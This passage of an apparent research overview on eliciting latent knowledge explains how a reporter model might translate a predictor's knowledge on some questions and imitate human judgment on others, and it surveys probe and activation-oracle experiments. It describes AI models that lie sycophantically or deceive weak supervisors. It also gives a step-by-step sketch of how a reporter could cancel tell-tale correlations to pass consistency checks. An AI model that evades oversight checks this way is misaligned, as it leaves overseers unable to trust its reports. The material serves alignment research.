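Suppose the video shows a safe diamond. A reporter that translates the memory accesses and then imitates human reasoning treats tampering and a successful defense as equally likely, so it reports a 50% chance that the diamond is safe. According to the predictor's figures, tampering is about 49 times as likely as a successful defense, so the chance is about 2%. The reporter has mentioned the crucial fact, but neither it nor the owner has used it.

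People can't correct this mistake by checking the reasoning, because the reasoning is their own. They also won't notice contradictions, as they might in an uninformed reporter's answers, because an informed simulator's answers are consistent with each other.

The planner can make this worse. If developers reject every plan for which the reporter translates an alarming fact, only plans whose translated facts are all reassuring remain. Some of these are safe, but others cause harm through something the reporter doesn't translate. For instance, if a thief tunnels past a closed door, the true report that the door is closed makes the false conclusion that nobody got in more convincing.

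### Answers that change with the wording or the situation

If the wording of a question affects whether the reporter translates or imitates, the reporter can answer yes both when asked whether the diamond has left the building and when asked whether it is still inside. An owner who asks only one of these questions cannot tell that the answer to the other would have contradicted it.

Rewording a question can disrupt attempts to read what a language model represents as true. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) looked for an "honesty direction", a pattern in a model's activations that separates honest from dishonest answers. The direction separated the two almost perfectly on the original wording of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The researchers then reworded 106 held-out questions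 by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the direction's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models and for all three kinds of rewording.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) points to a possible reason. It compared three ways of separating true statements from false ones in four families of models, using statements that looked less and less like the text the models were trained on. As its subtitle puts it, "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance". If so, unfamiliar wording may affect both the model's understanding of a statement and the method for reading that understanding.

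Neither experiment shows a reporter switching from translation to human simulation. A score near chance means the method has stopped working, whereas a simulator would keep giving the answers people expect. The setting also differs from the SmartVault. A language model processes the question, so rewording it changes the model's internal state. The SmartVault's predictor receives only the video and the actions, and the question goes to the reporter, so rewording the question could affect only how the reporter reads a fixed state.

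A change in the situation can affect the switch even if the wording stays the same. The Alignment Research Center describes a thief who puts up a screen showing a video of the diamond. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

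The simulator's answer changes at a point that people could work out from the speed of the camera, but a mixture's answer may also change at points that have nothing to do with what people can see. The Alignment Research Center imagines a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. Where it stores a fact might depend on the order in which it detected other facts, or on irrelevant details. If the reporter can translate claims from only some places in the list, a trivial change in the scene could determine whether it reports a theft or repeats what a human would believe.

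This gives the planner another way to find a blind spot. It can search for circumstances in which the predictor represents a familiar kind of theft in a form the reporter can't translate, so it doesn't need a new kind of theft that the reporter always misses. A reporter that correctly identified a hundred thefts of the familiar kind in testing might then miss the next one because some furniture in the vault was in a different place.

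### Whether a mixture is more dangerous than a human simulator

A mixed reporter should usually be safer than a pure simulator if people use both in the same way, because it can raise alarms that a simulator never would. To avoid raising an alarm, a plan has to mislead people about everything the mixed reporter simulates and avoid anything alarming that it translates.

Suppose that one plan in 100 is bad but gets past a human simulator, and one in 1,000 is bad but gets past the mixture. Among 100 independent plans, the chance of finding at least one is 63% for the simulator and about 10% for the mixture. Among 5,000 plans, it is at least 99% for both. If bad plans score higher than safe ones, a long enough search removes nearly all of the mixture's advantage.

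The argument that a mixture is more dangerous is that people won't use it in the same way. An owner who knows that the reporter only simulates human judgment will see no point in relying on it and will keep inspecting the vault. A mixture that has revealed several hidden facts seems to make the inspections unnecessary. In the following invented example, 20 thefts are invisible on video, the mixture reports 15 of them, and an inspection in person catches 80% of those that the reporter misses:

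| Reporter | Does the owner still inspect the vault? | Thefts that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | Yes | 4 |
| Mixture | Yes | 1 |
| Mixture | No | 5 |
| Human simulator | No | 20 |

The mixture does worse than the simulator only when we compare the third row with the first, where the owner has stopped inspecting because of the mixture's good record. If the mixture had reported 17 of the 20 thefts, only 3 would have gone unnoticed without inspections, and the owner would have been better off relying on it. The danger is greatest when a reporter translates enough to persuade people to drop other checks but not enough to replace those checks.

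A human simulator can also be trusted when it shouldn't be, because it answers correctly whenever people can tell whether an answer is right. If the owner mistakes it for a translator and stops inspecting, all 20 thefts go unnoticed. But this mistake should be easier to avoid than with a mixture, because a simulator never reveals anything people wouldn't have concluded from the same evidence. A mixture does reveal such things, and the discoveries that prove it isn't a simulator also make it look like a full translator.

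## What experiments show about models that are truthful only in part

An experiment can detect a mixed reporter only if it includes questions on which the truth and the human answer differ, and only if it scores each area separately. The following invented scores are for yes-or-no questions of that sort:

| Reporter | Questions about the door | Questions about tampering | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
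| Direct translator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Partial translator | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Translator that reads harder concepts less well | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Human simulator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A partial translator can have the same average accuracy as a coin toss, and only separate scores for each area distinguish the two. Separate scores also help distinguish imitation from a gradual loss of accuracy. A reporter that reads a concept badly drifts towards 50%, the score for guessing, while one that imitates mistaken people falls towards 0%. A score of 0% doesn't prove imitation, because any rule that happens to reverse the right answers would produce it. None of the experiments below follows this design in full, but each separates an area where a model or probe is truthful from one where it is not.

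### Language models with a switch put in on purpose

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that answer truthfully or not depending on a name in the prompt. They prepared 12 sets of two-answer questions and labeled each question twice, once correctly and once by a faulty rule. In the addition set, for example, the faulty rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the review set, the rule calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 listed positive words. They fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which made 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow the faulty rule when it contained Bob.

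Such a model switches between two ways of answering depending on the situation, which shows that one network can learn both. The researchers supplied the labels for both, so this doesn't show that training would produce them without such labels.

They tested whether linear probes could read the truth from such a model while it was answering as Bob. A linear probe is a very simple reporter that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and treats a high value as "true". They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe that reads the truth and a probe that reads the coming answer therefore fit the training data equally well, and only Bob's prompts can distinguish them.

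Mallen and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53. On Alice's hard questions, a probe trained on correct answers scored 0.87. The best method that learned only from Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, the share recovered was 89%.

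Probes attached to the network's middle layers mostly kept reporting the truth on Bob's questions, but some probes in later layers reported the answer the model was about to give. So of two probes with the same training data and similarly good scores on Alice's questions, one could behave like a translator and the other like a simulator of Bob.

Recovery also varied by subject. The best method recovered 92% of the difference on questions about which hemisphere a city lies in, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.862, against 0.867 in Alice's, so missing information doesn't explain the overall shortfall. A recovery of 40% might mean that a probe matches Bob's answers on some questions and the correct answers on others, or that its output has become noisy on all of them. The averages don't show which.

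Varied wording hurt some methods much more than others. One method learns without labels by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. With Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the difference when every prompt had the same form and none when the researchers mixed ten or more forms. The best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

Mallen and colleagues also fitted a detector to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and used it to flag anything unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The switch it detected affected every question in Bob's prompts and followed one simple rule per subject.

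Developers seem to have made some publicly available models untruthful only on certain topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested Chinese models on 12 politically sensitive topics, with 2 to 10 questions each. Qwen3 usually produces falsehoods about Uyghurs but occasionally answers truthfully, which suggests that it has the facts. The censored models could also classify their own false outputs almost as well as an uncensored model.

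These models are closer to ordinary use than the Alice and Bob models, but they still don't fail by simulating a human. Their false answers presumably follow an account they learned in training, not what a person would infer from the evidence. The testbed also contains only sensitive questions, so it doesn't measure how much more truthful the models are about everything else.

### Truth probes that work in some domains and fail in others

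Nobody has correct labels for every kind of question, so a probe trained on the kinds people can label has to work on the rest. Some results are encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and applied them to exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, these probes generally beat probes trained on 70% of the exam questions and tested on the other 30%.

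*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements separated true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, labeling true statements false and false ones true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

A human simulator scores 0 in the table above, but the score of 0 here has a simpler explanation. Suppose the early layers register only whether the words of a statement belong together. "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that read this would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one, while following the same rule for both.

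Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to explain why some probes transfer and others don't. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. They also built two sets of lies:

- **Sycophantic lies.** The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions. They asked again in the name of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer, and collected the cases where the model dropped its original answer for the user's.
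- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then went against what the user expected and counted as the lie.

Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the others. But on both sets of lies, these probes scored about 0.55, barely better than chance. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, worse than chance. It may have partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed, because its training data labeled true statements as lies.

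Sycophantic lies are the closest thing in these data to human simulation, because the model replaces its unprompted answer with one that a person believes. But the reporter here is the probe, not the model that tells the lies, and the probe's output, at 0.55, had almost nothing to do with whether the model was lying.

However, a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. The model therefore has some representation that separates honest from dishonest answers in all of these cases, but labels on ordinary statements were not enough to identify it. This is an experimental counterpart to the label gaps discussed earlier.

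Ying and colleagues also removed from the activations the directions that worked across domains, then trained new probes on what was left. Each was accurate in its own domain and close to chance in the others. Fine-tuning a model for chat seems to make transfer harder. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama's 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The study covers only linear probes, and an AI generated most of its statements, so some of the patterns may come from how that AI writes.

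A probe can also learn to detect something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave several methods pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They marked one solution in each pair at random, in different versions by having a character in the prompt agree with it, adding punctuation or changing the tense. Some methods learned from unlabeled examples of the task, and one learned from correct labels on a much easier task, comparing two numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B, performance fell most for the marks that stood out most to the model.

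Another of their tests used political statements, each with a rating for factual accuracy and an unrelated political leaning. The methods did well when the prompt was about the leaning, but most of them still followed the leaning when the prompt was about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues found no technique that worked reliably on such data, and combining several techniques helped only partly.

A probe that follows a character's agreement resembles a human simulator in that it reports somebody's opinion instead of the truth. However, it couldn't have been predicting what a sensible person would conclude, since the character agreed at random. The methods tested on political statements tracked the statements' leaning on both questions, so they succeeded at one and failed at the other without switching between approaches.

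### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Researchers can simulate a human supervising a more capable AI by having a small language model label data for a larger one. The small model's mistakes are easy to check.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, used this arrangement to study where a strong model makes errors. The models had to pick the harmless reply from a pair. The researchers trained a weak model on 4,000 pairs with human labels, had it label another 4,000 to train the strong model, and tested the models on 4,000 more. The models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, with more tests on Llama models. The researchers counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right reply a confidence of at least 0.75.

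They then trained a second copy of the strong model with a conflicting goal added. This was either a direct reward for harmful choices or extra training on helpfulness. The second copy got some pairs wrong that the first had got right. Yang and colleagues define a "deception score" from these lost answers:

score = lost answers that the strong model knew and the weak model did not / all lost answers.

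In the first experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as the supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the two models widened.

Interpreting such a score requires knowing what share of the test cases only the strong model knew. If that share were 30% and the losses fell at random, the score would be 0.3. Yang and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the score rises faster than the share of such cases as the strong model grows. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceiving weaker ones.

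The version with a direct reward for harmful choices could produce the pattern in a more mundane way. Let *w* be the weak model's confidence in the harmless reply, which is the strong model's training target, and let *m* be the strong model's own confidence. The extra reward applies only when *m* is below 0.5, and it has a weight of 0.5. The loss on such a pair is

−*w* ln *m* − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *m*) − 0.5 ln(1 − *m*),

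which is lowest at *m* = *w*/1.5. This value is below 0.5 exactly when *w* is below 0.75. If the strong model starts to get a pair wrong, a weak label above 0.75 pulls it back to the right answer, but a label below 0.75 leaves it where it is. The threshold for counting an answer as known to the weak model is also 0.75. Errors would therefore collect where the weak model is unsure simply because its labels there don't push back hard enough.

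This calculation assumes the strong model can fit each pair separately, and it can't be the whole explanation. The pattern also held at other thresholds, when the conflicting goal was helpfulness, and when the strong model saw only which reply the weak model preferred, without the weak model's confidence.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the scores, which fits the theoretical point that correct labels don't determine what a model does elsewhere. Having the weak model train an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one, lowered the scores somewhat.

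Yang and colleagues also compared a strong model trained on weak labels, without any conflicting goal, with one trained on correct labels. The errors again fell disproportionately on cases where only the strong model knew the answer. The researchers warn that the strong model may have learned the weak model's wrong labels, which they couldn't distinguish from deception. This complicates their study, but it is the more interesting possibility for the question of mixed reporters, because a model that learns its supervisor's mistakes is doing something close to simulation.

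*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower kind of error in Llama-family models. It reports the share of the strong model's errors in which its confidence in the right reply was below 0.25 while the weak model's confidence was between 0.25 and 0.75. This share ranged from 0.002 to 0.457 across eight combinations of dataset and training method. The training method with the highest share differed between the two datasets.

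The share rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Part of this follows from the definition, because a model that rarely gives extreme scores can rarely be confidently wrong. In the setting with the lowest share, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if they centered on 0.5, a score below 0.25 would be more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the setting with the highest share, the standard deviation was about 0.30. Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory because they come from only eight settings.

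Neither measure isolates imitation. If a strong model is confidently wrong where the weak model is undecided, it isn't repeating its supervisor's view, because the weak model has no firm judgment to copy. Repeating the supervisor's confident mistakes would be evidence of a simulator, but Osooli and colleagues deliberately exclude those mistakes. Yang and colleagues' category of answers unknown to the weak model includes both its confident mistakes and its unsure answers, and the score doesn't separate them.

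### Models that put activations into words

The systems most like the reporter in the SmartVault are verbalizers, which answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on a large and varied set of questions. The aim was for them to report information that is in the activations but not in the text, even for fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the training data.

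*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with testing activation oracles. An oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text. Its answers could match those of an oracle that truly reads the activations, but someone with the text could have worked them out. Like a human simulator, the oracle would be reasoning from the visible evidence, though with its own judgment instead of a human's.

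Li and colleagues found that a model given only the text answered the usual benchmark questions as well as a verbalizer did. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. This method matched or beat the trained verbalizer on four of the six kinds of fact, but did worse on athletes' sports and playing positions.

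They then gave the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. They invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The data came in three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used invented names and attributes. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes for Llama:

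| What the target model learned | Text only, no activations | Trained verbalizer with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer did reasonably well only when someone could have guessed the answer from the person's name. On the shuffled data, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. When asked what the target model had learned about a person, the verbalizer gave the answer that seemed likely from the name, which is a kind of imitation.

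Li and colleagues then taught the verbalizer about the invented people too, and its average accuracy rose to 24%. But when they applied it to a target model that had not learned about these people, it averaged 27%. A faithful translator would have scored close to zero, because the target model had no knowledge of these people to translate. The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and results may differ for larger models or for oracles with more varied training.

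Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the clearest case of a reader that fails on one particular concept. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for a guessing game. Each copy had a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and learned to give hints without saying it. They then trained oracles with identical questions but different activations. One oracle learned from the original model, and each of the others learned from a copy with a secret word. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy to become especially good at reading that copy, but the opposite happened:

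| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the secret word | Names it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for copies that learned only the game and gave hints willingly. For copies trained to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

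The table allows a rough split between general loss of accuracy and loss specific to the concept. Training on any copy with a secret word lowered accuracy by 23 points, and training on a copy with the same word lowered it by another 36. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a copy with two secret words, leaf and moon. The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Both oracles were reading the same model, so the blind spot comes from the oracle and its training.

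The oracle's internal activations still contained information about the word, since a linear probe on them could tell which of the five words was involved far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the oracle much more likely to give the right word. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to disregard the word because it was present in all the activations used for training, and something that never varies can't help answer the training questions.

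This failure follows a concept, as it would in a partial translator, and nobody intended it. But when the oracle failed to translate, it doesn't seem to have fallen back on human judgment. It often stayed confident and gave another word. When the copy was giving hints, a person who read them could often have guessed the word, so an oracle that relied on human judgment should have done better. The experiment also covers only one model, five words and an artificial game.

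### Answers for a stricter overseer than any in training

If a model's truthfulness depends on who is judging it, developers could try to use this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments that do so by describing to the trained model a better evaluator than any it encountered in training.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was given a sum of two one-digit numbers and a user's proposed answer, and had to state whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned *s*, which represented how suggestible the evaluator was and varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt showed *s* as a percentage between 33% and 100%. After training, the researchers set this percentage to 0% to represent a stricter evaluator than any in training.

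| Training | Accepts a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The rates in the middle column seem to be shares of all problems, about half of which contained a wrong answer, so without informative labels the model accepted nearly every wrong answer. With correct labels, the average combines six training runs that learned to follow the label and three that kept agreeing with the user.

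The experiment tests a smaller step to better oversight than it may appear to. Rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it whenever *s* was below 1, which was the case for every label below 67%. The model had therefore seen many evaluators for whom the truth earned the most reward, and the 0% label extended that pattern. In the SmartVault, the model would learn nothing from labels like these about tampering that every overseer misses. The model could also do one-digit sums before training, so the problem was whether it would contradict the user.

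The other experiment tested political balance. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on articles with four slants, two progressive and two conservative, and labeled each prompt with the slant. They then asked for an unbiased perspective, a label that had not appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the responses even-handed, against 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any training on the slanted articles, so labeling the prompts avoided a little under half of the loss. An unbiased perspective lies between the progressive and conservative ones, which may make it easier to reach than a standard higher than anything in the data. Balance is also different from truth. The judge came from the same family of models as the AI that wrote the training articles, so it may have favored that family's style.

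The arithmetic models accepted more wrong answers as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. Like the Alice and Bob models, they switch behavior depending on the situation, in this case being truthful for one kind of overseer and agreeable for another. Unlike the switch in the Alice and Bob models, this one also worked for a value outside the training data.

### Switch, fixed rule or gradual loss

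The experiments support different explanations to different degrees:

| Result | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|
| Probes recover less of the truth on harder questions | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probes trained on ordinary statements score 0.55 on sycophantic lies | Lost signal, because the labels covered too little |
| Early-layer probes reverse negated statements | One fixed rule that agrees with the truth on plain statements |
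| Methods follow political leaning when asked about accuracy | One fixed rule |
| Strong models err where the weak model is unsure | Weak labels exert little pull there; possibly also selection by the strong model |
| Verbalizers give the attributes that a name suggests | Reasoning from the text, with little sign of translation |
| Oracles miss the word they trained with | A gap specific to one concept, with no sign of imitation |
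| Answers change with a name or a description of the evaluator | A switch, which the researchers trained in |

Gradual loss explains many of the results, but it can't explain a score near 0 or why two oracles reading the same model have opposite blind spots. A fixed rule explains the reversed statements. The opposite blind spots require something that treats some concepts differently from others, so they come closest to a partial translator's switch between translating and imitating.

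A partial translator must report what an AI knows on some subjects and imitate human judgment on the rest. No experiment here shows one system doing both without being trained to. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles read some concepts from another model, but when they failed on one, they did not fall back on what a person would infer. Li and colleagues' verbalizers fell back on a likely guess, but there was little evidence that they read the other model's knowledge on any subject.

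To distinguish lost accuracy from imitation of human labelers, an experiment would need questions with many possible answers. A reporter that has lost accuracy would then make scattered errors, while one that imitates its labelers would repeat their specific mistakes. Counting the two kinds of error separately for each concept would show where a reporter translates what the AI knows, where it imitates human judgment, and where it reads the AI's knowledge inaccurately.

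## Finding where a reporter stops translating

Someone who relies on a mixed reporter needs to know which answers come from the predictor and which imitate human judgment. The impossibility theorem for perfect labels implies that correct labels can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of answer match them. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs, such as contradictions between answers, sudden changes between similar situations, and which parts of the predictor's state an answer draws on.

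Most of these ideas began as training penalties meant to favor a direct translator over a human simulator. Developers could also use them to test a finished reporter, which would weaken some of the counterexamples below. A penalty favors any reporter that has a trick for avoiding it, but a reporter is less likely to have a trick for passing a test that played no part in its training. This advantage disappears if developers keep discarding reporters until one passes, because the test then selects for tricks as a penalty does.

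### Contradictions between answers

Christiano and colleagues propose running one predictor on many inputs and checking whether the reporter's answers are consistent with one another. Their main example is the earlier one, in which people don't understand the significance of a pattern of repeated memory accesses, here called *X*. Given *X*, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and the human assigns 1%, while both assign a 1% chance to a successful defense. The video should therefore look safe in about 50% of situations with *X* by the predictor's estimates, but in about 2% by the human's.

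In the human's model, a successful defense and tampering are equally likely when the video looks safe. Over all situations with *X*, the human simulator reports each of them in 50% × 50% = 25% of cases. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video, whereas independent events would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts.

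Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing the simulator's negative correlation, which seems to be a by-product of inferring causes from a video. The events may not be independent in reality, since a vault might have the resources for only one of them, but the simulator would still imply a stronger negative correlation than the translator does. The check needs only the forecast videos and the reporter's answers, so nobody has to know the truth to run it.

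They compare only the two pure reporters. The table below extends their numbers to mixtures, which is an inference from their example. The last column counts cases where the video looks safe but the reporter reports neither a safe diamond nor tampering.

| What the reporter translates | Diamond safe | Tampering | Both | Video looks safe, neither reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1% | 49% | under 1% | 0% |
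| Nothing | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 0% |
| Diamond's safety, uninformed | 1% | 25% | under 1% | about 24% |
| Tampering, uninformed | 25% | 49% | about 25% | under 1% |
| Diamond's safety, informed | 1% | about 49% | under 1% | 0% |
| Tampering, informed | about 1% | 49% | under 1% | 0% |

One uninformed mixture translates whether the diamond is safe and simulates whether anyone tampered with the camera. In the human's model, if the video looks safe, either the diamond is safe or someone tampered with the camera. The mixture's answers include at least one of these in at most 1% + 25% = 26% of cases, but the video looks safe in 50%. So in at least 24% of cases, the reporter's answers are that the diamond is gone and the camera is working, although the video shows a diamond.

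The check for negative correlation would miss both this mixture and the one that translates only tampering, because neither gives negatively correlated answers. Counting unexplained videos catches this mixture. The one that translates only tampering reports a hacked camera and a safe diamond together in about a quarter of cases. The human's model allows this combination but predicts it in only about one in 200 safe-looking videos.

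An informed simulator avoids the contradiction, here by giving the correct answer. Once it has translated that the diamond is gone, tampering is the only explanation for a safe-looking video under the human's model, so it reports tampering. It still errs only in the rare cases where the diamond is safe and the camera is hacked too. Because the safe diamond already explains the video, it puts the probability of tampering at 1%.

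A reporter's answers can contradict the human model even if the reporter never switches from translating to imitating. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy. A direct translator would correctly report that the diamond looks safe on video, that it is gone, and that the camera is untouched. These answers can't all be true in a human model that doesn't include copies. So before blaming the reporter, people would have to ask whether their own model is missing a possibility.

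### How a reporter could learn to look consistent

If training penalizes inconsistency, a bad reporter can learn to avoid it. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to do this:

1. Simulate the human to get probabilities for all the facts the human cares about.
2. Look for a property of the situation, such as *X*, that would make simulation produce a telltale correlation between two other facts.
3. Adjust the answers about those two facts to cancel the correlation, without changing anything the human can observe.
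4. Repeat this for enough properties to lower the penalty.

In the second step, the reporter has to know which way the human is wrong. In the example, it must know that safe-looking videos are more common with *X* than the human expects. The obvious way to find out is to run the predictor on many situations with *X*, but that would take so much computation that translation might be faster.

An intermediate model that runs quickly removes this obstacle. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human model of size *N*, an intermediate model of size 2*N* and a predictor of size 10¹² × *N*. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human's, the human is probably wrong. If running a model takes time in proportion to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take about two billionths of the time of one predictor run. The reporter can therefore correct for many human errors in far less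 time than it would need to translate.

They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage. Such a check might work partly because the reporter doesn't know which other situations people will compare with this one. They liken this to a result in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers who cannot confer than by questioning one. However, a cheating reporter could look more consistent than the translator, since the human's model contains real errors that honest answers will contradict.

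Informed simulation may be a simpler way for a mixed reporter to pass a consistency check, because it uses facts the reporter has already translated to make the answers within each situation consistent. A consistency penalty might therefore turn an uninformed mixture into an informed one. This would improve the answers when the translated facts settle the question, as they do when the diamond is missing but the video looks safe. When they don't, as when an open door raises the chance of theft to only 1%, the penalty would hide the switch from translating to imitating without correcting the answer.

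Researchers have applied much simpler consistency rules to language models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true and, when comparing replies, the rule that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. These rules wouldn't expose a simulator, because a person with a common misconception also accepts exactly one answer to each question. Canavan and colleagues point out that researchers often evaluate such methods on balanced training sets and on questions to which the model has a definite answer. The techniques they tested were also unreliable without these conditions, and a vault's records would lack at least the balance, since thefts are rare.

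### Jumps between nearly identical situations

Sam Marks, an entrant in the ELK contest, proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. For example, the thief described earlier puts up a screen faster on each attempt, and on the tenth the human simulator stops reporting the theft.

The Alignment Research Center says the jump occurs because the simulator works backwards from an observation to the state of the world, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous. To penalize such jumps, developers could look for pairs of inputs that put the predictor in nearly the same internal state, then compare the reporter's answers. They could limit the comparison to questions on which people expect gradual change, such as the positions of objects.

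The place where a mixed reporter's answer jumps could help identify the switch between translating and simulating. Suppose the reporter translates the diamond's position but simulates whether a screen is in front of the camera. Across the ten attempts, its answer about the diamond stays "in the thief's bag", while its answer about the screen flips from yes to no at the tenth, exactly where a person watching the video would lose sight of the screen. This suggests simulation. If the switch depends on how the predictor stores a fact, an answer might instead jump when someone moves a chair.

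A series like this reveals a switch only where the translated and simulated answers differ. If the diamond is safe and looks safe, the reporter can switch from translating to simulating without changing its answer. Developers would therefore need a series of hidden thefts, and they can stage only the kinds they know how to carry out.

The penalty can fail when a small change in the predictor's internal state corresponds to a large change in the world. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, for example, inserting "not" changes its state very little but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly, while the simulator's may change more smoothly. Developers could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but even a slight change in a ball's momentum can make an abrupt difference to its position a few seconds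 later. The Alignment Research Center has not found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems or reliably favors the translator.

This objection is weaker against a test on staged situations. Developers who set up the ten attempts themselves know that the thefts are almost identical, so they don't need the predictor's state to measure how much the thefts differ.

### Which parts of the predictor an answer reads

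Several contest entrants tried to use the fact that the human simulator needs the forecast video and the direct translator does not. Some would penalize a reporter for each part of the predictor it reads. Others would train a second model, a reconstructor, to predict the video from the parts the reporter reads, and penalize the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded.

Developers could hide the forecast video from a finished reporter and see which answers change. If the answers about the door stay the same but those about tampering turn into guesses, the reporter is probably translating what the AI knows about the door and imitating human judgment about tampering.

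A reporter that chooses what to read as it goes can defeat the penalties and the test. In the earlier example of a robber who hacks the camera and steals the diamond later, such a reporter stops once it works out what a human will believe, and never reads the video. Hiding the video would leave its false answer unchanged, so developers would mistake the answer for a translation. The reconstructor has the same weakness, because the parts that determine a human's belief need not be enough to predict the video.

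Developers could instead fix a small set of parts for each question in advance. This would work if the predictor always stored the same kind of fact in the same place, as a cell-by-cell model of the Game of Life does. If the location depends on the order in which the predictor detected things, a reporter with a fixed set could not answer most questions.

Another proposal is to give each of many reporters a random subset of the predictor's state, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. The Alignment Research Center replies that this can fail if simulation needs far fewer parts of the state than translation does. Suppose translation needs 10,000 particular parts and simulation needs 10 others. The best chance of getting a subset that allows only translation comes from removing each part with a probability of one in 10,000. Translation is then still possible in about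 37% of subsets, but simulation is impossible in only 0.1%. About one subset in 2,700 allows translation alone, and developers would still have to find the reporter that received it.

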